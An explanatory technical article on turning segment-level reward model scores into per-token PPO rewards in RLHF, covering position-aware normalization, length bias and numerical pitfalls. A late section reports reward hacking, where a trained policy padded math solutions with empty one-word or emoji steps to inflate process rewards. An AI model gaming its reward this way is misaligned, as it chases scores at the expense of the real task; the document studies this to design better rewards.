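# Turning segment rewards into per-token PPO training signals

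## Segment scores and the per-token reward vector that PPO uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people tend to prefer. Finally, they use a reinforcement learning algorithm to shift the language model toward answers that score well. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this last step.

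PPO needs a reward for each token, but most reward models produce a single score for a complete answer. A newer kind of reward model scores each short segment of the answer instead. This still gives fewer scores than tokens, so some procedure has to turn the scores into per-token rewards. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and some train better models than others.

### Models, data and objective

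A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. For example, *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists "Brit", "cod" and "redd" among the tokens of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end token.

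The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model being trained. In reinforcement learning generally, a policy is anything that maps a situation to probabilities over actions. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of the reinforcement learning stage, used only for comparison.

Preference data consist of prompts $x$, each with two responses and a human label that marks one of them, $y^w$, as better than the other, $y^l$. A standard reward model $r_\phi$ takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Its training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss,

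$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^w) - r_\phi(x,y^l)\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the annotator preferred $y^w$. Only the gap matters. Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a raw score of zero has no special meaning, and PPO implementations usually rescale the scores before using them.

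The reinforcement learning stage then looks for a policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It discourages the policy from drifting far from the reference model. The reward model approximates human judgment imperfectly, so a policy that drifts too far can produce poor text that still scores highly. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yin and colleagues kept it at 0.01, the default in OpenRLHF, the open-source training library they built on.

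### One token, one decision

PPO was developed for long sequences of actions, so applying it to text means treating generation as such a sequence. In a response of $n$ tokens, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$, and the action is the next token $y_t$. Each action receives a reward $r_t$, and the list $(r_1, \dots, r_n)$ is the reward vector.

The return-to-go from token $t$ is

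$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i .$$

PPO credits each token only with rewards that arrive at that token or later, since a token cannot affect what came before it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that dropping the earlier rewards changes the noise in the training gradient but not its expected value. The discount factor $\gamma$ can shrink distant rewards, but RLHF implementations almost always set it to 1. Lambert argues that the reward concerns the quality of the whole answer, so there is no principled reason to count some tokens' contributions less than others'.

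A high return is hard to interpret on its own, because some prompts are easy. The value function, or critic, provides a baseline for comparison by predicting the return-to-go from the text so far, written $V(s_t)$. In practice, the critic is another language model that outputs one number per token. It is commonly about as large as the policy, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that this adds substantially to memory use and computation.

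The advantage of a token is $A_t = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$, where $Q$ is the expected return after choosing $y_t$. It measures whether the token was better or worse than the policy's average choice at that point. Nobody knows $Q$, so PPO has to estimate the advantage from the rewards and the critic. The building block is the critic's one-step prediction error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

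with the value after the final token equal to zero. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these errors with decaying weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{n-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}.$$

GAE carries information about later rewards back to earlier tokens while limiting noise. Software uses the second form to compute it in one backward pass from the end of the response.

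The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is $\delta_t$, which is fairly steady but includes any error in the critic's prediction one token ahead. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $G_t - V(s_t)$. This removes their errors but exposes the estimate to all the randomness of a single sampled response. Lambert gives $\lambda = 0.95$ as a common default for language models. The critic is also trained on these quantities by regression. Its target at each token is $\hat{V}_t = \hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$, and its loss is the squared distance to that target.

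The policy itself improves by maximizing the clipped PPO objective,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

PPO's clipped objective makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely, in limited steps. If a token has a positive advantage and its probability is already more than $1+\varepsilon$ times its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the gradient for that token is zero. The gradient is also zero if the advantage is negative and the probability has fallen below $1-\varepsilon$ times its old value. Yin and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that sampled the current batch of responses, not the reference model. The reward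 vector affects the policy only through the advantages, and the critic only through the critic's targets.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is an alternative to PPO that drops the critic and compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, but that interest in critics has since returned. In more than 1,200 training runs, they found that PPO generally performed better at small batch sizes, while GRPO often matched or overtook it at larger ones.

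### The reward vector for a whole-response score

Write $k_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$ for the log-ratio at token $t$, and $R$ for the reward model's score of the complete response, after any rescaling. The usual reward vector is then

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta k_t, & t < n \\ R - \beta k_n, & t = n. \end{cases}$$

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) describes this as the standard arrangement for PPO in RLHF. In a ten-token response, the first nine entries contain only a KL term, and the tenth also contains $R$. Individual KL terms tend to be small. With $\beta = 0.01$, a token that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model receives a penalty of $0.01 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.007. A token that is less probable under the policy than under the reference model receives a small bonus, but the terms are a penalty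 on average over the policy's own samples.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the KL penalty splits into one term per token. The score does not split this way and goes on the last token, because only then is there a complete response to score. The entries of the vector therefore add up to $R - \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the quantity in the overall objective.

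A single score for the whole response is a weak signal for long text. A 500-token answer that explains something well but ends on a false claim gets one mediocre score, and nothing in the reward vector separates the good sentences from the bad one. Training has to separate them statistically, using many other responses that share some of the same parts. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which such sparse rewards increased the variance of the gradient and lowered sample efficiency, so the model needed more sampled text to improve by the same amount.

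GAE passes little of the final reward directly to early tokens. The reward enters the advantage of a token $d$ positions earlier with direct weight $(\gamma\lambda)^d$, which is about 0.006 at 100 tokens when $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$. Otherwise, information about the ending reaches early tokens only through the critic's predictions along the way, which may be poor. In *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied math problems with a single right-or-wrong reward on the final token. They attribute unreliable mid-response value predictions to the sparsity of that reward, and note that GAE uses those predictions at every token.

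Ahmadian and colleagues argue that if the only real reward concerns the full response, there is no need to model partial responses, and it makes more sense to treat the whole response as one action (the bandit setting). In their experiments, a basic policy-gradient method beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, depending on the dataset and base model, and PPO earned less reward the further they lowered $\lambda$ from 1. This is a serious objection to running PPO on a whole-response reward, though the results of Wei and colleagues suggest that whether a critic helps depends on batch size and task. The objection is weaker for segment rewards, because some intermediate tokens then have rewards of their own, and the case for PPO depends mainly on how good those rewards are.

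### Reward models that score segments

Yin and colleagues score segments instead of individual tokens. A segment is a run of consecutive tokens that receives one score, the segment reward, and ideally it is long enough to carry a complete unit of meaning. They argue against scoring every token because many tokens mean little by themselves. For example, the contribution of "cod" depends on whether the next tokens turn it into "coding" or "codify", but the usual reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for "cod" can't take those tokens into account.

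To find the boundaries they use the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when one continuation is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. After "the Sierra Nevada mountain", for instance, the next word is very likely "range". At the start of a new phrase there are many options. So token $y_i$ starts a new segment whenever

$$\mathcal{H}\big(\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big) > c_{\text{ent}},$$

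where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts and $c_{\text{ent}}$ is a cutoff. They set the cutoff to 1.75 for Microsoft's small Phi-3 models and 2.0 for Llama-3-8B, and saw segments of up to about twenty tokens. Other reward models come out of the same rule at extreme settings. A cutoff of 0 makes every token its own segment and a cutoff of 1,000 leaves the whole response as one, which is how they built the token-level and whole-response reward models for their comparisons.

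Nobody has labeled the individual segments, and the method does not require it. For a response with $K$ segments and segment rewards $r_1^{\text{seg}}, \dots, r_K^{\text{seg}}$, the reward model's overall evaluation is the average,

$$e_\phi(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j^{\text{seg}},$$

and training puts $e_\phi$ into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the whole-response score. The loss falls when segments typical of preferred responses score higher and segments typical of rejected responses score lower. Ordinary preference pairs are enough for this. Process reward models, which score the steps of a worked solution, typically need human labels for each step.

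Averaging the segment scores is a judgment call that Yin and colleagues made after reading examples from their data, in which the preferred responses seemed better on average because they contained a few key phrases. They warn that other datasets may need a different way of combining scores. The preference labels also constrain only the average. No segment's score is checked against a human opinion of that segment, so it is safer to think of segment rewards as a learned division of credit than as measurements.

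### From segment scores to a policy update

Each round of PPO training with such a reward model has the following steps, in the order Yin and colleagues use.

1. Sample a response from the policy, cut it into segments with the entropy rule, and run the reward model to get one raw reward per segment.
2. Normalize each raw reward by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both of which depend in their method on the segment's position in the response.
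3. Place the normalized segment rewards on tokens, so that every token has a number $\tilde{r}_t$, which may be zero.
4. Subtract the KL penalty to get the finished reward vector, $r_t = \tilde{r}_t - \beta k_t$.
5. Run GAE backward over the vector to get the advantages, and add the critic's predictions to get its new targets.
6. Update the policy with the clipped objective and the critic with the squared error.

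Everything from the KL penalty onward is standard PPO code, because the segment-specific work is done before the PPO routine starts. This is much of the approach's practical appeal. The usual whole-response reward vector is the special case of a single segment whose reward goes on its last token.

The entropy rule uses the supervised model rather than the policy, so the criterion for a boundary stays fixed while the policy changes. Normalization can only happen once the response is complete, because a segment's relative position depends on the total number of segments. The rewards are normalized before the KL penalty is applied, so $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the normalized rewards, regardless of the reward model's original scale.

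A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. Take a response of ten tokens in three segments, with these invented raw rewards:

| Segment | Tokens | Length | Raw reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3–7 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 8–10 | 3 | 1.80 |

Reward model training would use only the average of the three segment scores, 2.68/3 or about 0.89, while PPO maximizes a sum of rewards, here 2.68. Adding 1 to every segment's score would not change the preference loss, because both averages in each pair would rise by 1. But the sum that PPO maximizes would rise by 3 for this response and by 30 for a response with thirty segments, so an arbitrary constant in the reward model could train the policy to write longer answers.

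## Normalizing a segment's reward by its position in the response

To rescale a whole-response reward, most open-source PPO code takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the reward model's scores on a fixed set of responses, called the calibration set, and replaces each new score $R$ with $(R-\mu)/s$. Typical scores then lie near zero with a spread of about one. Segment rewards need similar rescaling, but the choice of mean matters much more because the software subtracts it once per segment.

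### The constant that preference labels do not determine

Take two segment reward models that agree on everything, except that one scores every segment $c$ higher than the other. For a response with $K$ segments, the average that enters the preference loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(r_j^{\text{seg}} + c\big) = e_\phi(x,y) + c .$$

The constant cancels in the gap $e_\phi(x,y^w) - e_\phi(x,y^l)$ even if the two responses have different numbers of segments, so both reward models fit the preference data equally well. The constant a reward model ends up with is a by-product of its starting weights and training.

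PPO maximizes a sum, and there the constant does not cancel:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(r_j^{\text{seg}} + c\big) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j^{\text{seg}} + cK .$$

Each additional segment adds $c$ to the response's total reward, which favors responses with more segments if $c$ is positive and fewer if it is negative. A whole-response reward does not have this problem, because every response receives the same $c$ exactly once, which gives the policy no reason to prefer one response over another.

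The effect can reverse which of two responses PPO favors. The running example has an average segment reward of 0.89 and a sum of 2.68. A longer response with six segments that each score 0.50 has a sum of 3.00, so PPO favors it, even though the reward model's averages imply a 60% chance that an annotator prefers the shorter response. Subtracting 1 from every segment's score changes the sums to −0.32 and −3.00, so PPO favors the shorter response, while the predicted chance stays at 60%. The reversal happens at $c \approx -0.11$.

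The bonus or penalty is applied once per segment rather than once per word. The entropy rule starts a new segment wherever the supervised model's next-token prediction has high entropy, so a positive constant favors less predictable text as well as longer text.

The constant can be large. The configuration file for the same project's token-level reward model, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a mean of about −1.26. If that is the average score of a token, PPO on the raw scores would lower the total reward of a 500-token answer by about 630 points because of its length alone.

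One remedy is to fix the constant while training the reward model. The training library Swift has an optional extra term in its preference loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two responses' scores. Applied to segment averages, the term would be

$$\eta\,\big(e_\phi(x,y^w) + e_\phi(x,y^l)\big)^2 ,$$

where $\eta$ is its weight. A shift of $c$ adds $2c$ inside the square, so exactly one value of $c$ minimizes the expected penalty, namely the one that makes the average response score zero. Swift sets the weight to zero by default, which leaves the constant free. Some reward designs avoid the issue altogether. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025), a sentence's reward is the change in score that the sentence brings about, so constants cancel, and in *S2T-RLHF* (2026) the sentence rewards are shares of one whole-response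 reward.

Normalizing rewards before PPO also removes the constant, without changing the reward model. If every segment scores $c$ higher, the mean of the calibration scores is also $c$ higher, so subtracting the mean cancels $c$. This works for any mean of the same reward model's segment scores, so it doesn't determine which segments to average over.

### Why a single mean fits badly

Yin and colleagues found that normalizing with the global mean and standard deviation of all segment rewards in the calibration set did not train a good model. They saw that many responses began with greeting-like phrases, which carry little information about the answer and tend to score low, so these segments get clearly negative rewards under a global mean. They argue that PPO then discourages greetings that a good answer needs, producing an "impolite LM". More generally, they found that the average and spread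 of segment rewards vary between the early, middle and late parts of a response.

Another option is to normalize every segment's reward with the mean and standard deviation of the final segment rewards across responses. This mimics the whole-response case, where the only score comes at the end, but it compares greetings and intermediate steps with the endings of other responses.

Low rewards for opening segments discourage greetings when the policy can leave them out. A greeting in front of an answer adds a segment with a negative reward, so dropping it raises the total. If the normalizer uses a mean that suits openings, an ordinary greeting adds roughly zero and the incentive to drop it mostly disappears. Subtracting the same amount from every opening segment does not change which opening scores highest, so a more informative opening would still score higher than a greeting in the same position.

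A good critic doesn't solve this, because subtracting its predictions as a baseline leaves the objective unchanged, and an extra low-scoring segment still lowers the total reward. The critic could learn that rewards near the start of the response tend to be low, and subtracting that expectation would make the advantages less noisy.

### Fitting the mean and standard deviation

Yin and colleagues make the mean and the standard deviation functions of the normalized location $p$, the segment's index divided by the number of segments in the finished response. They estimate both functions once, before PPO starts:

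1. Draw 60,000 examples at random from Preference-700K, the collection of public preference datasets that also trained the reward model. Each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.
2. Cut each response into segments and score them with the segment reward model. For segment $j$ of $K$, record $p = j/K$ and the raw reward.
3. Group the rewards by $p$, and compute the mean and standard deviation at each location.
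4. Fit one line to the means and another to the standard deviations, with $\log p$ as the input to both:

$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma .$$

During PPO, the software then normalizes each new segment reward as

$$\hat r_j^{\text{seg}} = \frac{r_j^{\text{seg}} - \text{Mean}(p_j)}{\text{Std}(p_j)}, \qquad p_j = \frac{j}{K}.$$

Normalization uses functions instead of a table of calibration means because sampled responses vary in their number of segments. If a new response has 37 segments, its fifth segment is at location 5/37, where a table could have few or no entries. The fitted lines give a value at every location.

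Using $\log p$ rather than $p$ lets the functions change quickly near the start of a response and slowly near the end, which makes sense if openings differ from the rest of the response. Going from 1/30 to 2/30 changes $\log p$ as much as going from 1/2 to 1. At $p = 1$ the logarithm is zero, so $b_\mu$ and $b_\sigma$ are the fitted mean and standard deviation for a final segment.

Yin and colleagues fit the line with Huber regression, which penalizes small errors by their square and large errors only in proportion to their size, so a few outlying locations have limited influence on the fit. The Huber regressor they name, from the scikit-learn library, finds its coefficients iteratively, although they describe the coefficients as closed-form solutions, which would be true of ordinary least squares. Reproductions of the method will probably differ slightly depending on whether they use Huber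 regression or ordinary least squares.

The index has to start at 1. Counting from 0, as many programming languages do, would give the first segment $p = 0$, and $\log 0$ is undefined. Numerical software typically returns minus infinity for it, which makes both functions infinite and their ratio not a number (NaN). This invalid value spreads from the first segment's reward into the loss. Counting from 0 would also put the final segment at $(K-1)/K$ instead of 1.

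The running example uses the invented functions $\text{Mean}(p) = 1.0 + 0.5\log p$ and $\text{Std}(p) = 0.8 + 0.2\log p$, with natural logarithms. The last column uses a global mean of 0.9 and a global standard deviation of 0.8, which are also invented.

| Segment | $p$ | Raw reward | Mean(p) | Std(p) | Normalized by position | Normalized globally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.60 | −0.13 |
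| 2 | 2/3 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.13 |

To one decimal place, the position-aware rewards are 0.6, −1.0 and 1.0. The two methods nearly agree on the second and third segments but disagree on the first, whose score of 0.80 is well above the typical 0.45 for that position but slightly below the global mean. Global normalization therefore gives a negative reward to an opening that is better than average for its position. The negative sign depends on the numbers chosen. With a global mean of 0.75, the illustrative function's average over three segments, the first segment would get 0.06, which is positive but still far below 0.60.

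### What changed when the normalizer changed

Yin and colleagues compared four ways of normalizing segment rewards by training the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini Instruct with each. They evaluated the trained models on three benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and measures how often the judge picks the model's answer over a reference answer. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user queries and measures wins against GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. MT-Bench averages the judge's scores over 80 two-turn dialogues.

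| Normalizer | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | AlpacaEval length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) | Arena-Hard length (tokens) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model before PPO | 18.89 | 14.41 | 1,473 | 25.1 | 490 | 7.33 |
| None | 19.64 | 24.10 | 2,446 | 29.9 | 625 | 7.25 |
| Global mean and deviation | 17.34 | 22.11 | 2,420 | 31.3 | 639 | 7.14 |
| Final-segment mean and deviation | 20.30 | 24.72 | 2,551 | 29.2 | 641 | 7.10 |
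| Position-aware | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 593 | 7.65 |

Position-aware normalization came first on every quality measure, and its answers were shorter than those from the other three PPO runs. On AlpacaEval it leads by more than ten percentage points, which is large compared with the standard error of about 1.5 points for a win rate on 805 prompts. The evidence from Arena-Hard is weaker, because the lead over global normalization is 2.7 points and the standard error with 500 prompts is about 2.

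The other three normalizers did surprisingly badly. They raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by 8 to 10 points over the starting model, but they also made answers 64% to 73% longer, and controlling for length removed almost all of the gain. All three scored lower on MT-Bench than the model did before PPO. Ordinary PPO with a whole-response reward reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.05%, higher than with any of these three, so whether segment rewards helped in this experiment depended on the normalizer.

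It's less clear why. Global normalization removes the undetermined constant, yet answers averaged 2,420 characters with it and 2,446 with no normalization. Either the raw rewards already had a mean close to zero or something else was controlling length. The run with final-segment statistics is harder to explain, because it produced the longest answers. If openings score low and later segments score higher, subtracting a final-segment mean from every segment should make most rewards negative and push the policy toward short answers. The effect of a constant offset on summed rewards is a real hazard, but it does not explain these lengths by itself.

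Position-aware normalization also changes both the mean and the standard deviation, and no run pairs a position-dependent mean with a constant standard deviation. The normalizers produce rewards of different sizes, which changes the relative weight of the KL penalty at a fixed $\beta$. The table has only one run per setting, all on one small model, so it doesn't show how much scores vary by chance. A ten-point gap would probably remain if these problems were fixed, but the ranking among the three weaker normalizers might change.

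### Rewards that depend on text not yet written

Because $p$ depends on the total number of segments, later text changes it for every earlier segment. Suppose the policy continues the running example with a fourth segment whose raw reward is exactly 1.00, the illustrative mean for a final segment. Its own normalized reward is zero. But the earlier segments now sit at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 instead of 1/3, 2/3 and 1:

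| Segment | Raw reward | Normalized, $K=3$ | Normalized, $K=4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.08 | −1.00 | −0.87 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 1.00 | | 0.00 |
| Sum | | 0.60 | 1.35 |

Adding an exactly average segment more than doubles the total. It moves all three original segments to earlier relative positions, where the expected reward is lower, so the same text gets a higher normalized reward. This brings back a length bonus in another form. The size of the bonus depends on the real coefficients, and it would become a penalty if the fitted mean fell steeply enough toward the end of a response.

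PPO also credits this bonus to the wrong tokens. The tokens in the fourth segment increase the rewards on segments 1 to 3, but PPO credits a token only with rewards at or after its own position. Ignoring earlier rewards is harmless only when a token cannot affect them, and position-aware normalization makes earlier rewards depend on later tokens. The policy can instead learn to favor early tokens that tend to lead to long answers, such as a phrase that announces a list of ten items. The rewards are also harder for the critic to predict because they depend on the unknown final length.

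A deeper reason to doubt $p$ as the measure of position is that the reward model processes text from left to right, so an opening segment's raw score can't depend on how many segments follow. The same opening gets the same raw reward in a response of 3 segments as in one of 30, but with the illustrative numbers the fitted mean is 0.45 in the first case ($p = 1/3$) and −0.70 in the second ($p = 1/30$). Long responses may open differently from short ones, which would justify some difference. But if greetings score low because they come first, position should be measured by the segment's index rather than its share of the response.

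The mismatch is easiest to see in short responses. The only segment of a one-segment response has $p = 1$, so the formula treats it like the last segment of a longer response. The first segment of a two-segment response has $p = 1/2$, so the formula uses the same mean for it as for the fifteenth segment of a thirty-segment response.

### Standard deviations near or below zero

Because $\text{Std}(p)$ is modeled as a straight line in $\log p$, it can fall below zero, which is impossible for a standard deviation. With the illustrative functions, it reaches zero at $\log p = -4$, or $p \approx 0.018$, which is the position of the first segment in a response with about 55 segments. The table shows how the opening segment of the running example, with a raw reward of 0.80, is affected as the response gets longer.

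| Segments in response | Mean(p) | Std(p) | Normalized reward of segment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.580 | 0.60 |
| 10 | −0.15 | 0.339 | 2.80 |
| 30 | −0.70 | 0.120 | 12.5 |
| 54 | −0.99 | 0.0022 | about 814 |
| 55 | −1.00 | −0.0015 | about −1,230 |

In a response with 30 segments, the normalized reward for a decent opening outweighs everything else in the response. With 54 segments, it would overwhelm the training batch. With 55, its sign flips, and PPO penalizes better openings more heavily.

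Responses of this length are common. Yin and colleagues report that their position-aware model averaged 593 tokens per answer on Arena-Hard, and that segments averaged 10 to 22 tokens for entropy cutoffs between 1.75 and 2.25. At those segment lengths, a 593-token answer would have about 27 to 59 segments.

The published algorithm divides by $\text{Std}(p)$ without setting a minimum value. Neither the paper's appendix on the normalizer nor Hugging Face's *phi-instruct-segment Model Card*, the page for the released segment reward model, lists the fitted coefficients, so neither shows how close the actual line came to zero. The good training results suggest that the line was flatter than the illustrative one, or that the problem was rare enough to do little damage. A new reward model or a lower entropy cutoff would give a different line and more segments, and the problem might then do more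 damage.

The fit also has the least data at small $p$. Every response with an even number of segments contributes data at $p = 1/2$, but only responses whose segment count is a multiple of 53 contribute at $p = 1/53$. Yin and colleagues do not mention weighting locations by their number of observations. Without weighting, a location with two rewards counts as much as one with tens of thousands, and a location with a single reward has a measured deviation of zero, which can lower the fitted line.

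The usual safeguard against division by zero, adding a small constant to the standard deviation, is not enough here. The reward scaler in d3rlpy, a reinforcement learning library, uses 0.001 by default. This works for a standard deviation measured directly from data, which is never negative, but adding 0.001 to −0.0015 would leave the result negative and even closer to zero. Setting a minimum standard deviation would work better. With a minimum of 0.3, the first segment in the 55-segment response would get a normalized reward of about 6 instead of −1,230. Another option is to fit a line to the logarithm of the standard deviation and exponentiate the result, which is then always positive but can still be very small.

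Position-aware normalization centers the reward but doesn't cap its size, so a bound on the normalized reward itself would limit any large values that remain. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends that rewards in reinforcement learning be bounded and based on a centered score.

### Calibration data that grow out of date

The two functions describe the responses in the calibration set, half of which annotators rejected, and they stay fixed while PPO changes the policy. PPO also takes its prompts from a different dataset, UltraFeedback. The normalized rewards may therefore be off center from the first batch, and training moves them further from center.

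Suppose the policy improves until its segments score, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above the calibration mean for their positions. A response with $K$ segments then has an expected total reward of $0.3K$, or 0.9 for three segments and 9 for thirty. Better segments should earn more, but the policy can also raise its total by writing more segments of the same quality. This is the same length bonus that the undetermined constant can create, but here it comes from training progress. Early in training the effect could reverse, because a policy whose segments score below the calibration mean gains by stopping sooner.

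Position-aware normalization doesn't seem to have lengthened answers much more than PPO with a whole-response reward did. Answers on AlpacaEval grew from 1,473 characters to 2,257 with the normalization and to 2,164 with the whole-response reward. But Yin and colleagues trained for only two passes over the prompts, and a longer run would give the policy more time to move away from the kind of responses in the calibration data.

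Refitting the functions on recent samples would keep the rewards centered, but it would also change the critic's targets during training. Many PPO implementations already standardize the advantages within each batch, but this can't replace a correction for position because it subtracts the same number from every token's advantage, regardless of the token's position in its response. It also happens after GAE has combined the rewards of different segments.

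## Other ways to remove position and segment-count effects

Position-aware normalization depends on a curve fitted before PPO starts, but other methods don't need one. Some reward a segment for how much it changes a running score, and others compare it with segments at the same step in other responses to the same prompt. Summing rewards creates an incentive to write another segment whenever its expected reward is above zero, and all of these methods have to deal with that.

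### When an extra segment pays

If a segment earns +1 with probability $q$ and −1 otherwise, its expected reward is $2q-1$, which is positive when $q$ is above one half. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses rewards of this kind to train a model that answers questions from supplied passages. A relevance model gives −1 to each sub-sentence (text between commas or semicolons) that is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and +1 to the others. A factuality model scores each sentence +1 or −1, and a third model gives the whole answer a single score for completeness. The standard weights for relevance, factuality and completeness are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

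After training, 51.3% of sub-sentences passed the relevance model and 81.6% of sentences passed the factuality model. The average reward before weighting was therefore about 0.03 per sub-sentence and 0.63 per sentence, so a typical extra sentence raised the total mostly through factuality. The answers got longer as the relevance weight fell:

| Setting | Test or development set | Relevance pass rate (%) | Factuality pass rate (%) | Average length |
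| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance weight 0.4 | Test | 63.7 | 76.0 | 74.92 |
| Relevance weight 0.3 | Test | 51.3 | 81.6 | 98.66 |
| Relevance weight 0.2 | Test | 42.5 | 86.0 | 109.63 |
| Relevance weight 0.3 | Development | 51.6 | 82.5 | 101.76 |
| No relevance model | Development | 24.9 | 77.1 | 179.31 |
| No factuality model | Development | 71.6 | 64.0 | 78.08 |

Wu and colleagues explain the lengths by content. The relevance model penalizes background information, so a high weight favors direct answers, and without that model the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. The link to mean reward is an inference, but it fits the numbers. What matters is the expected reward of the next sentence the policy might add, which can differ from the average. Suppose that sentence has two sub-sentences and passes both models at the rates in the run without a relevance model.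 With relevance weight $w$, its expected reward is

$$0.5\,(2 \times 0.771 - 1) + 2w\,(2 \times 0.249 - 1) \approx 0.27 - 1.00\,w .$$

This is +0.07 at a weight of 0.2, −0.03 at 0.3 and −0.13 at 0.4, so the extra sentence is a net gain only at the lowest weight. The calculation leaves out the completeness model, which probably also gives longer answers higher rewards. Lowering every relevance and factuality reward by the same amount would test the inference, because it would preserve the gap between good and bad segments but reduce the gain from each additional segment.

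The evidence is clearer when every reward is positive. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on math problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and a process reward model added a score between 0 and 1 for each reasoning step, so six extra steps scoring 0.9 each were worth more than a correct answer. The policy learned to write many short, empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, and one such solution received a total reward of 146.42. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, fell from 24.90% before training to 11.16% after the first pass through the training data. Training on correctness alone raised it to 30.58%.

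The surveys *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) both list producing too few steps, as well as adding unnecessary ones, among the ways policies exploit reward models.

Gao and colleagues subtracted the mean by standardizing process rewards, but this did not solve the problem: accuracy fell from 29.66% in the second pass to 12.36% by the fifth. Subtracting the mean removes the bonus for an average step. However, a policy can still gain by repeating a kind of step that scores above average, both with this method and with position-aware normalization.

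Dividing each reward by the number of segments makes PPO maximize the average segment reward, the same quantity that enters the preference loss, but high-scoring filler can still raise that average. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a correct solution enough times, the padded version got a higher return than the original under this rule. A length penalty on each step failed the same test.

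### Rewarding the change in a running score

Another approach is to score the text so far and reward each segment for the change it makes. Let $\Phi_j$ be the score of the prompt plus the first $j$ segments. The reward for segment $j$ and the total are

$$r_j = \Phi_j - \Phi_{j-1}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j = \Phi_K - \Phi_0 .$$

The intermediate scores cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last scores, not on the number of segments.

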